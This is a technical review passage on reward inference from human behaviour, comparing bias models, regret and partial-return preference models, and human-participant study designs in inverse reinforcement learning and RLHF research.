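A gain of 100 then feels only about twice as good as a gain of 10. With $c=2$, a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The full set has eight biases, each with a number that sets its strength.

| Part of the update | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisation | Boltzmann noise | Better actions get more weight, but the person can take any action |
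| Transition beliefs | Illusion of control | Raise probabilities to the power $n$ and rescale |
| Transition beliefs | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply the probability of each outcome by $e^{\omega\times\text{value}}$ and rescale |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Replace $r$ with $f_c(r)$ |
| Sum of present and future | Extremal | Aim for the best single moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopic discount | Lower $\gamma$ |
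| Discounting | Limited horizon | Stop after $h$ rounds of updates |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic | Discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones |

The person in the delayed-reward example has a myopic discount, with $\gamma=0.5$, and also chooses noisily.

### Matched and crossed inference

Suppose the later reward in that example is worth either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and the observer sees eight choices. The person may or may not halve the value of a reward for each step of delay, and the observer may or may not assume that they do. The table shows the average log loss, the score based on the posterior probability of the true reward. An observer who ignored the choices would score 0.69.

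| | Observer assumes no discounting | Observer assumes halving |
|---|---|---|
| Person does not discount | 0.21 | 1.06 |
| Person halves values | 4.86 | 0.49 |

The two matched results, 0.21 and 0.49, come from different people, each watched by an observer with a correct model of that person, so they measure how informative each person's behaviour is about the reward. Here the choices of the person who doesn't discount are more informative, but this doesn't justify assuming that anyone else doesn't discount.

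Comparing results along a row shows the effect of a wrong assumption, because the person stays the same and only the observer changes. Wrongly assuming no discounting adds 4.37 to the log loss, and wrongly assuming halving adds 0.85. The matched observer was certain to have the lowest average log loss in each row, because no assumed model can do better on that measure than the model that generated the choices. It was not known in advance how large the gap would be, or that both mismatched observers would have done better by ignoring the choices.

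### Biases that reveal the reward

Most of Chan and colleagues' paper concerns matched inference, in which the observer knows the person's bias and its strength. In each of their 20 random worlds, every action leads to one of two randomly chosen states, and the person earns a reward on leaving any of three particular states. The observer watches 3, 15 or 30 steps and applies Bayes' rule exactly to the 64 candidate reward functions. An observer who kept the uniform prior would have a log loss of $\ln 64$, or about 4.16.

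For every bias except prospect bias, seven of the eight tested, there was at least one strength at which the biased person revealed more about their reward function than a perfectly rational person did. The researchers had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from. The advantage grew as the behaviour got longer. With 30 steps, the most informative person was an optimist with $\omega=3.16$, followed by one simulated with the illusion-of-control formula at $n=0.1$ and a Boltzmann-rational one with $\beta=10$.

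A second experiment, on a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice with holes and two prizes, shows why. A rational person takes a detour around a hole to reach the larger prize, worth 4, whether the smaller prize is worth 0 or 1. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize whenever it is worth anything. Only the short-sighted person's route therefore shows whether the smaller prize has any value.

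Chan and colleagues prove that this difference can be as large as possible. In their simplest example, one action gives a reward of $\theta$, a positive whole number, and the other gives none. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever $\theta$ is. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$, so an observer who knew $\beta$ and the exact probability could calculate $\theta$. In practice, the observer sees only a limited number of choices. At $\beta=1$, the person refuses the reward about once in 149 choices if it is 5 and once in 404 if it is 6, so telling these values apart would take hundreds of observations.

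The third experiment simulates a driver who wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer knows which.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The log loss column covers four possible weights on speed, so an observer who kept the prior would score $\ln 4$, or 1.386. The driver with a horizon of 7 merged in much the same way under all four weights, which revealed almost nothing about the weight. With a horizon of 3 or 5, the driver merged if the weight on speed was low but went off the road to overtake if it was high enough, and this mistake made the short-sighted driver more informative. A log loss of 0.824 matches the score of an observer who could tell one weight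 from the other three but couldn't separate those three. A log loss of 0.690 is close to the score of an observer who could only sort the weights into two pairs.

Horizons of 3 and 5 rank differently on cosine similarity and return, but both columns are weaker evidence than the log loss column because they come from a single true reward. Chan and colleagues also started the search for the best-fitting reward at the true weights, to avoid a poor local solution. This starting point may partly explain a cosine of 0.999, and a search begun elsewhere might have produced larger errors at every horizon.

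### The cost of assuming noisy rationality

Chan and colleagues then ran crossed inference, in which the person had one of the other biases but the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=10$. In the random worlds, this could give a higher log loss than keeping the prior. The harm from the wrong assumption was also far greater than the differences between correctly modelled biases. The harm was large in the driving task too.

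In the ice grid, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby prize because they never consider the distant one. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant prize can't be worth much more than the nearby one, but the person would have walked the same way even if it were worth far more.

In many cases, an observer who assumed the correct type of bias but the wrong strength still inferred the reward function much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming a similar but incorrect type of bias could also help. For example, when the person had a limited horizon and the observer assumed a lowered discount factor, or the reverse, inference was better than under the Boltzmann assumption. These results matter more in practice than those where the observer assumed the exact bias, because nobody will know a real person's exact bias.

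Some misspecification does little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, under the maximum causal entropy model, assuming the wrong rationality constant $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward. A crossed test that varied only $\beta$ could therefore show a large parameter error but no policy regret.

Log loss can also exaggerate how much an inference error matters in practice. In the table for the delayed-reward example, the observer with the worst log loss, 4.86, would still make no bad decisions in the original environment. Both candidate values for the delayed reward, 2 and 6, are greater than the immediate reward of 1, so waiting is right either way.

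### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues scored crossed inference by the behaviour it leads to. They also tested whether an algorithm could learn the bias instead of assuming one.

Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven rewarded squares. One was optimal and five were biased: a short-sighted planner, two who misjudged probabilities in opposite directions, and two hyperbolic discounters. The naive discounter doesn't foresee temptation and stops at a small reward on the way to a large one, while the sophisticated discounter takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid being tempted. They also made a noisy version of each, for a total of 12.

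A value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate rounds of the Bellman update, is used to learn the bias. In the first method, the algorithm receives 7,000 of the person's policies with the true rewards and adjusts the network until it reproduces those policies. It then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that would make the network produce the person's policies in 1,000 further cases.

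The second method has no known rewards. This is a problem because, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, a person who pursues a reward acts exactly like one who avoids its opposite. Shah and colleagues therefore first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, and only then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Without this first step, the average score was only 2.6% of the best possible return.

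For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person and kept it fixed. They also tried an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour. The next table shows the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two rows are averages of the paper's separate results for each simulated person.

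| Simulated people | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Bias learned, some rewards known | Bias learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six without noise | 86.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| Six with noise | 47.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 | 48.1 |
| All 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average over the 12 simulated people, both ways of learning the bias did better than either fixed assumption, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But most of that gain came from correctly modelling whether the person was noisy. An observer who knew only whether each person was noisy, and used that to choose between the optimal and Boltzmann assumptions, would average 85.7%. Learning the bias improves on that by 3.8 percentage points when some rewards are known and 0.7 points when none are. The 3.8-point gain comes mainly from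 the noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom learning the bias with some rewards known scored about 99% and the Boltzmann assumption about 76%.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural planner's errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The exact planner reached 98.1% for the optimal person, while the networks that learned the bias reached between 86% and 89%. The exact planner also did better than these networks for each of the five biased people without noise, even though its human model was wrong and theirs was fitted to the person.

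The task was also easy to do well on, even with a wrong model of the person. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer could score well just by finding the most rewarding square, because the best plan is to go there and stay. A bias that affects the person's route but not their destination would then barely lower the observer's score. A wrong model might have done more damage in an environment where the observer had to weigh rewards against risks.

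They also measured how well each method predicted the person's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal person, the second method without its initial training predicted 72.4% of actions, more than any other method, but earned only 2.6% of the available reward. The exact planner predicted 25.7% of actions and earned 98.1% of the reward.

In a later paper, *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do without the planner. They use examples of behaviour and reward to train a network that takes a set of trajectories and a state, and directly outputs the reward for that state. They prove that with enough data this approaches the best inference that the behaviour allows, and they report near-ceiling performance on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. This result supports the view that the neural planner limited the earlier methods.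 But the method requires the people it learns from and the people it is later used on to behave in the same way, which researchers can guarantee only in simulation.

### Two preference models in a hundred worlds

In the 100-world test by Knox and colleagues, the partial-return model and the regret preference model labelled the same random pairs of three-step segments. Each model then learned from the preferences it had generated, so inference was matched for both.

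The regret preference model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model at all seven dataset sizes, with or without noise in the labels. With 300 preferences, for example, it succeeded in 97 worlds and the partial-return model in 86. The difference in returns was significant at the 5% level in 12 of the 14 comparisons.

These results show that regret labels are more informative about the reward. A label based on partial return reflects only the rewards within the segment's three steps, whereas one based on regret also reflects how good the final position is. This advantage depends on segment length. When Knox and colleagues lengthened the segments to 20 steps and removed the noise, the two models performed about equally well. They point out that prominent work on training language models uses segments of a single step. At that length, preferences based on partial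 return don't depend on the discount factor, while preferences based on regret still do.

The gap between the regret and partial-return preference models can widen when outcomes depend on chance. In one set of 10 worlds, entering certain squares gave an equal chance of gaining 1,000 or losing 50, while a safe square gave a reward of 50. The regret model led to near-optimal policies in all 10 worlds and the partial-return model in none, even though each had learned from labels generated by that same model. A person who judges by partial return prefers a lucky gamble to the safe square and the safe square to an unlucky gamble. The differences in reward are so large that noise almost never reverses these preferences, so the labels show the order of the three outcomes but not whether the gamble is worth taking on average.

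Knox and colleagues then crossed the models, so that each learned from the other's labels. Each model did best with its own labels, and the partial-return model did better with regret labels than the regret preference model did with partial-return labels. So for each set of labels, the model that matched their source did better than the other. The crossed results therefore rule out the idea that the regret preference model is the better choice however people form their preferences, which the matched comparison alone might have suggested.

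The difference between the two crossed results fits the finding that an observer who mistakes the optimal advantage for a reward can still plan well. Knox and colleagues suggest that the regret preference model may be more sensitive to people who depart from it. They don't find this worrying because their human participants did not seem to judge by partial return, but that evidence doesn't come from the simulation.

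### People who are still learning

All the simulated people so far follow a fixed policy. Real people often improve with practice, so an observer who treats early attempts as settled behaviour uses a misspecified model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mathematically, with the example of a recommendation system for someone who is still finding out which kinds of film they like.

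The first example is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks to zero. This regret is the learner's own loss, separate from the observer's policy regret. Observing such a learner may reveal only the best action. For example, a learner that always takes the same action has no regret if all actions are equally good, and also if only that action has any value. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so no observer can infer the correct reward in both, however long they watch.

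The observer can still act well. In a problem with a single state, the observer can assign a reward of 1 to the learner's latest action and 0 to every other action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this estimate loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. Policy regret per step therefore approaches zero, although the error in the estimated reward may never shrink.

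More is possible if the learner is Boltzmann-rational about its current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate approaches the truth. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and turns the frequencies $p_t(a)$ into rewards:

$$R_t(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log p_t(a)+\text{constant}$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total error in this estimate. If the learner's errors total about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, the observer's total is about the same, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the observer's average error per step tends to zero. The result assumes that the observer knows $\beta$ and that no action becomes too rare.

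This kind of misspecification is therefore less harmful than overlooked impatience. As the data grows, the learner's early mistakes make up a smaller share of it, whereas in case A of the delayed-reward example, more data only makes the observer surer of the wrong value. The theorems don't give the size of the error for a short record of a real learner, where early mistakes matter most.

### Circularity

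In a matched simulation, the experimenter uses the same equations to generate the behaviour and to interpret it. The test measures the most that anyone could learn from a given kind of behaviour, though critics could fairly call it circular because some success is built in. Chan and colleagues present their matched results as the best case for an observer who already understands the person. If even that observer can't recover the reward, as with the driver who plans seven steps ahead, a better human model won't help, and the experimenter needs different behaviour or a different environment.

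Crossed simulations are less circular, but the experimenter still chooses both the simulated bias and the mistaken assumption about it. They can support the conclusion that if people plan only a few steps ahead, assuming noisy rationality will make them seem to value nearby things too much, but they can't establish whether people do plan this way. Testing many combinations helps, including assumed models that are only roughly right, because a human model that recovers rewards well from many kinds of simulated people is a safer choice than one that does so only for people simulated with that same model.

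Details of the algorithm can also introduce circularity. Starting a search at the true reward gives the observer information that no real observer has. Knox and colleagues approximate regret using a set of policies prepared in advance. To avoid a similar problem, they removed any policy that was optimal under the true reward, which made the task harder for the model they favoured.

### Choosing the strength of a bias

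Chan and colleagues tried many strengths of each bias and statistically compared the most informative one with the rational person. The rational person had no setting to tune, so the comparison favours the biases. The differences were highly significant, but even small differences would have been, because the test drew on hundreds of thousands of simulated results from only 20 worlds.

Chan and colleagues plot the results for every strength of bias, and the gridworld gave similar results, so the claim that some strengths are more informative than rationality still stands. But it doesn't follow that a typical biased person is easier to learn from, because real people's biases aren't selected to be informative, and many of the settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. An experimenter interested in typical people could take the strengths from psychological studies before running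 the simulation, or choose them in one set of worlds and test them in another.

Some of the best-performing settings also describe people who are unlikely to exist. The formula for illusion of control did best at $n=0.1$, where the person underestimates their control and thinks a move that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds only 55% of the time. At $\omega=3.16$, an optimist who faces two equally likely outcomes, one worth 1 more than the other, believes the better one has a 96% chance. Chan and colleagues' formulas also give each person only one bias, while real people have several at once.

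Unrealistic simulated people can still be useful for testing an inference algorithm, just as engineers test bridges with loads that traffic will never produce. They also show that behaviour is informative when it changes with the reward. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would work only if the training succeeded and the robot's model of the person included the short-sightedness. If people kept planning as usual, the robot would be making a crossed inference, with the losses that Chan and colleagues found in their experiments.

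## Human participants who are taught a reward

Simulations cannot show which human model describes real people, and testing the models on real people requires knowing the reward they are pursuing. In a common method described by Knox and colleagues, the experimenter teaches participants a goal, or pays them to pursue it, and gives the inference algorithm only their choices. The experimenter then scores the inferred reward against that goal.

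### Induced value

Experimental economists faced the same problem decades earlier. To test a theory of markets, they needed to know how much each buyer valued the goods on sale. Vernon Smith developed a solution in seminars at Purdue University between 1964 and 1967. Smith (1976) calls it induced value theory in *Experimental economics*.

The experimenter invents a commodity and promises to pay each buyer a set amount for each unit they buy. Suppose a buyer can claim $5 for the first unit and $3 for the second. A buyer who wants money should buy one unit if the market price is $4 and two if it is $2. The commodity has no use except to claim this money, but Smith points out that shares and banknotes also get their value from the rights they carry.

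The experimenter doesn't need to know how much each person likes money. Let $M(x,y)$ be the payment for amounts $x$ and $y$ of two goods, and let $u$ be the person's utility for money. The rate at which the person will trade one good for the other is

$$\frac{\partial u(M)/\partial x}{\partial u(M)/\partial y}=\frac{u'(M)\,\partial M/\partial x}{u'(M)\,\partial M/\partial y}=\frac{\partial M/\partial x}{\partial M/\partial y}$$

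The utility term cancels, so the payment rule alone determines the trade-off. This doesn't hold for gambles, because the shape of $u$ affects the choice. Someone may prefer a certain $5 to an even chance of $12 or nothing because extra dollars matter less and less to them. If the true reward is measured in dollars, this reasonable caution looks like a bias.

Vernon L. Smith's basic condition is nonsatiation, which means that if two options differ only in how much money they pay, and choosing takes no effort, people always take the one that pays more. By 1982 he had added saliency and dominance. Saliency means that the payment depends on what participants do, in a way they understand, so a flat fee for turning up doesn't count. Dominance means that the payment outweighs anything else participants dislike or value about the experiment. Smith also warns that people may care about the process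 of deciding, the result itself and what others receive, none of which appear in the payment rule.

### The delivery task

In Knox and colleagues' delivery task, participants judged the driving of a van on a 10 × 10 grid. An ordinary move costs $1, a move on brick costs $2, and a roadblock costs an extra $1. The van earns $1 for a coin and $50 for reaching the destination, but loses $50 if it hits a sheep. The instructions stated all these dollar amounts and told participants to maximise the van's profit.

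Participants first drove the van on small maps, each designed to teach one or two rules, and then drove twice on the map used in the study. Next they saw 40 to 50 pairs of segments, each three moves long, and said which segment they preferred. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Knox and colleagues designed the task so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to find. This made the test harder for the regret preference model, which assumes that people recognise optimal decisions.

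The researchers recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid each $5. They removed 58 people who scored too low on a comprehension test, and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 preferences.

Because the researchers knew the reward, they could test how well each human model predicted these preferences before inferring a reward. They put the taught reward into each model, fitted only the reward's scale, and calculated the cross-entropy on held-out preferences. This is the average negative log probability that the model gives to people's answers, so a lower value means better predictions.

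| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Equal odds for every pair | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Three parts of regret, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

In the delayed-reward example, two human models fitted the same choices equally well because the observer could adjust the reward to suit each model. Here the reward is fixed, so adjusting it can't make up for a wrong model's errors. The regret preference model has a real but modest lead, with the two scores corresponding to geometric mean probabilities of 54% and 56% for the answers people gave. The size of the lead also depends on which pairs people saw, and the researchers deliberately included many for which the models predict different answers.

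The last row of the table shows where the regret model goes wrong. When each move has only one possible outcome, a segment's regret is the value of its starting position, minus the reward collected, minus the value of its final position. Fitting a separate weight to each part shows how much it mattered to people. Relative to a weight of 1 on the reward collected, the final position had a weight of 0.94 and the starting position a weight of −0.53. The regret model sets these weights to 1 and −1, and the partial-return model sets both to 0. People therefore cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about what it earned, but they gave its starting position only about half the weight that the regret model assumes.

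To test recovery, Knox and colleagues randomly divided the preferences into equal-sized sets and used each model to infer a reward from each set. They then planned with each reward and calculated the normalised return of the resulting driving, which is 0 for random driving and 1 for the best possible driving.

| Number of sets | Preferences in each (approximate) | Policies scoring above 0.9 | p-value for the difference in returns |
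|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | More often with the regret model | 0.076 |
| 50 | 36 | More often with the regret model | 0.003 |
| 20 | 91 | More often with the regret model | 0.007 |
| 10 | 181 | Always, with both models | 0.028 |
| 5 | 362 | Always, with both models | 0.043 |
| 2 | 906 | Always, with both models | Not tested |
| 1 | 1,812 | Always, with both models | Not tested |

Even where both models always passed, the regret model gave the higher return for every set except three of the sets of 181. The seven rows all reuse the same 50 people's preferences about one map, so they aren't independent confirmations. The p-value of 0.043 is also slightly too low, because an exact two-sided version of the same test can't give a value below 0.0625 with only five pairs of results.

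The advantage was less clear in transfer environments. Knox and colleagues tested the inferred rewards on 100 new maps with the same true reward and found no significant difference between the models at any sample size. With 91 and 362 preferences, the partial-return model failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often, but the overall pattern was too uneven for a firm conclusion.

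### Extra pairs for the partial-return model

These results include a second batch of pairs that the researchers collected only to help the partial-return model. With only the 1,437 preferences in the first batch, the regret model's policy had a normalised return of 0.999, while the partial-return model's policy had a return of −12.7, far worse than random driving.

The cause was the undetermined constant shift. In every pair in the first batch, both segments had the same number of moves before the task ended, so fitting the partial-return model couldn't determine whether an ordinary move cost or earned money.

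The second batch supplied the other 375 preferences (an appendix gives 311). It included pairs in which only one segment ended the task and pairs in which both segments ended it, but at different times. When Knox and colleagues removed only the pairs with segments that ended early, the partial-return model's score fell back to −12.7, so their absence was enough to explain the failure.

On the first batch alone, the regret model had an enormous advantage, but most of it came from the choice of pairs. Knox and colleagues were right to give the rival model the pairs it needed. Its failure without them is still useful to know about, since many real datasets lack such pairs.

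### Changing how people judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit a human model, whereas researchers usually look for a model that fits people. They taught every participant in an experiment the same reward, randomly assigned them to different interfaces, and measured whether their preferences moved towards a target model. This design uses the interface to alter the model that generates their preferences while holding the true reward fixed, which is otherwise possible only in simulation.

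In the table, accuracy is the share of preferences that the noiseless target model predicts correctly. The last column compares rewards inferred from the treated group's preferences with those inferred from the control group's, using the target model for both.

| Change to the interface | Target model | People (treated, control) | Accuracy (control, treated) | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
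| Display each segment's statistic | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6%, 75.3% | Better |
| Display each segment's statistic | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9%, 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7%, 75.5% | Poor |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8%, 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new domain | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0%, 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new domain | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9%, 72.6% | Better |
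| Reworded question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8%, 65.2% | Better |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9%, 68.7% | Better |
| Reworded question, with chance events | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8%, 69.4% | Better |
| Reworded question, with chance events | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9%, 61.2% | Mixed |

In the display experiment, participants saw either the partial return or the regret of each segment while they compared the two segments. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their preferences moved strongly towards the model based on the number they saw. This interface could not be used in ordinary settings because calculating the numbers requires the true reward. The effect on the inferred rewards is hard to interpret, because pairs from a second batch like Knox and colleagues' made up 46% of the preferences from the group that saw partial returns but 21% of the control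 group's. The partial-return model may have learned better rewards from the group that saw partial returns because that group's data contained more of the pairs the model needs.

The training experiment removed this difference by giving all three groups the same 500 pairs. The treated groups learned to calculate partial return or regret, then practised on 18 pairs and received feedback on 12 of them. The researchers then asked the partial-return group which path had the highest "score so far" and the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group's question has a correct answer, so its preferences partly measure how well people add up scores. Asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people gave average ratings of 4.2 out of 7 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, so many in the partial-return group were apparently following a rule they only partly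 agreed with.

The new-domain experiment tested whether training carries over to a new game. After the same training with the van, participants learned a spaceship game with different rewards and compared segments from it. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating than the partial-return group, but its average was 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), so fatigue may not be the whole explanation.

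They also point out that the control group already followed regret closely, leaving less room for improvement. By cross-entropy, the regret model fitted this untrained group better than the partial-return model fitted the people trained in partial return. By accuracy, the regret model fitted worse, at 72.9% against 86.3%, so which group conformed more closely depends on the score.

Rewording the question is the easiest change in practice. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved preferences significantly towards partial return, but asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly change how well the regret model fitted.

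The final experiment added tunnels that send the van to a random place. With chance involved, regret differs from a third statistic, the change in expected return, which adds the reward collected to any rise in the best expected return between the segment's start and end. A lucky outcome raises this statistic but doesn't affect regret, which depends only on the decision. The question meant to favour this statistic asked which path people would "prefer to start with". It significantly improved the fit of the regret model but not that of the intended model. Researchers therefore can't assume that a question will have the effect they intended.

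These studies are small, except for the display experiment. Ten people who each compare 50 pairs supply about 500 preferences, and the main significance tests treat each preference as a separate observation. But answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values. The researchers judged the improvements in inferred rewards from graphs, without a significance test.

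### Better fit but a poor reward

Training people in partial return raised the partial-return model's accuracy from 53.7% to 75.5%, but the rewards it inferred from their preferences often led to bad policies. The same model did well with preferences from people trained in regret, even though their training matched the model less closely.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure to the undetermined cost of a move. To make the experiment more realistic, they built most segments from random actions, and only 72 of the 500 pairs included a segment that ended early. They tested this explanation by adding 50 pairs in which one segment reached the destination early and the other did not end. The partial-return model then reached near-optimal performance more often for every group and sample size, while the regret model's results hardly changed.

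The test supports their explanation, but more reliable labels may also have contributed to the improvement. The extra pairs were of the missing kind, but a program labelled them using the partial-return model and the true reward, which made the labels more reliable than human answers. Having people label the same 50 pairs would show how much of the improvement came from the pairs themselves.

The success of crossed inference may be another case of an optimal advantage mistaken for a reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they did not test it.

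### False beliefs about the controls

People can adopt the right goal and still act strangely because they misunderstand what their actions do. Reddy and colleagues (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied such mistakes in 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft. They modeled players as acting sensibly given their beliefs about the controls, which may be wrong. They treated the goal of the game as known and inferred each player's beliefs from unassisted play.

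The program then used the inferred beliefs to help players. Roughly, it inferred the effect a player expected from an action and performed the action that would have that effect in the real game. The inferred beliefs explained players' actions better than the game's real dynamics did, and the assistance was effective.

Nobody can observe a player's actual beliefs, so Reddy and colleagues treat successful assistance as evidence that they inferred those beliefs correctly. This evidence is indirect, because a program that infers the wrong beliefs might still help, for example by making the craft easier for everyone to steer. Low policy regret has a similar limitation, since it can also result from a wrong human model.

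The study nevertheless shows why teaching the goal isn't enough. Suppose a player wants to land but thinks the engine is weaker than it is, so they fire it for too long and keep rising. An observer who assumes they understand the engine might infer that the player wants to stay in the air. The ten lander players in Hong and colleagues' study could have had similar false beliefs.

### Do participants adopt the taught reward?

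The main objection to this method has four steps:

1. The experimenter scores an inferred reward by its distance from the taught reward, or by the taught reward that it earns.
2. These scores measure recovery only if participants acted on the taught reward.
3. Participants also want to save effort, avoid boredom and finish quickly, and some misunderstand the instructions.
4. Their choices can look exactly like those of someone who understood and adopted the reward but has a bias.

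If all four are true, a human model can score well because it happens to compensate for boredom or confusion, even if it describes people's decision-making badly.

The delayed-reward example shows how this could happen. A participant learns that the later reward is worth 2 and that delay doesn't matter. They don't discount, but waiting bores them, and each of the two steps feels like a loss of 0.75. They value waiting at 0.5 and wait 38% of the time, as does the person who halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. An observer who assumes halving infers that the later reward is worth 2, which matches the taught value, so their model of the human appears correct. Someone who misread the instructions and thinks the later reward is worth 0.5 would also wait 38% of the time.

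Teaching another group a different value would help expose the mistake. If the later reward is worth 6, the bored participant values waiting at 4.5 and waits 97% of the time, while someone who halves values waits 62% of the time. The observer who assumes halving would now infer 18. Knox and colleagues taught everyone the same reward, so their data can't be used for this check.

In the delivery task, confusion about the reward could favour one human model over another. A participant who thinks the aim is to collect coins will prefer segments with many coins, and may look like someone who judges by partial return. A better understanding of the reward could also look like an effect of training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that if an interface had merely taught people the reward, their preferences would fit both human models better than other groups' preferences did. But in their display,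 training and reworded-question experiments without chance events, each target model best fitted the group that had been steered towards it.

That reply shows that better understanding can't be the whole effect, but it could still be part of it. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rank the regret group above the control group even on how well the partial-return model fits. So learning to calculate regret may have taught people something about the reward as well as a way of using it.

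### What payment, tests and filters can do

Payment is the first of experimenters' three main defences. Smith's saliency condition requires pay to depend on what people do, but Knox and colleagues paid a flat $5, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also paid flat fees. The dollar amounts in the instructions were the van's, not the participants' pay. These studies therefore teach people a goal without inducing a value for it in Smith's sense, and they rely on participants' willingness to pursue it.

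Paying for performance is difficult when people only compare segments. To reward correct preferences, the experimenter has to decide which segment is better, and the answer differs between the human models being compared. Paying people for choosing the higher partial return would train them to judge by partial return. Paying participants a share of the profit when they drive the van themselves would be safer, because it gives them a reason to care about the goal without training them to compare segments in a particular way. However, they would still have little reason to concentrate on the comparisons.

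Researchers can also use a comprehension test to exclude participants who didn't understand what they were taught. Knox and colleagues asked seven questions worth one point each, gave half marks for some partly correct answers, and removed anyone who scored below 4.5. They chose this threshold after looking at the distribution of scores, to balance how well participants understood the task against how much data remained.

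Some of the test questions may have influenced the comparison. One asks whether running into a roadblock can ever be a good choice, and another asks the same about entering the brick area. The correct answer to both is yes, because a small loss now can lead to a better result later. People who focus on immediate outcomes are more likely to get these questions wrong, and are also the most likely to judge segments by partial return. The test may therefore have excluded some participants whose judgments would have supported the partial-return model. Publishing each model's fit with and without the excluded participants would show whether removing them affected the comparison.

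The third defence is to filter out careless answers. Knox and colleagues discarded all of a participant's data if the participant preferred hitting a sheep even once. Someone who sees ten pairs where one segment hits a sheep and the other doesn't, and who picks the wrong one by accident 5% of the time, has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts occasional errors of this sort, though they should be rare when so much is at stake. The filter therefore makes people look more consistent than they are.

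After both steps, only 35% of participants remained. The results therefore describe people who understood the task and stayed attentive, which is sensible if the aim is to test human models under good conditions. But inattention, forgetting and confusion are part of the irrationality that human models are supposed to capture, and the results don't measure how well a model handles them.

Filtering can also undo random assignment. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed nine of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. They replaced everyone they removed, so each group ended with ten people. Learning about regret may have helped people pass the test. The control group contained only the roughly half who passed without that help, while the regret group contained almost everyone assigned to it, so the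 difference between those groups can't be attributed to training alone. The researchers lost the excluded data for the display experiment and don't know how many people they removed.

### People or the interface?

The control groups suggest that people have a default way of forming preferences, even if a new question or a short course can change which human model fits best. In all four experiments without chance events, the regret model predicted the control group's preferences more accurately than the partial-return model did, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without such a default, a ranking of models might reflect the interface more than the people using it.

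The control groups weren't free of influence, however. While learning the task in the display experiment, all participants saw the regret of their own driving, labelled "opportunity cost", which could have encouraged them to judge segments by regret. In the training experiment, the control group saw only the partial return of their driving, yet the regret model predicted their preferences better than the partial return model did (68.8% to 53.7%). This is stronger evidence that people judge by regret by default, because what they saw should have pushed them towards partial return.

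That default may not extend far beyond these tasks. Both domains are grids with a destination, a disaster and a small penalty for each move, and participants had just practised reaching the destination. Knox and colleagues expect training and interfaces to influence people's preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research that treats such preferences as survey answers, which depend on the question as well as the person.

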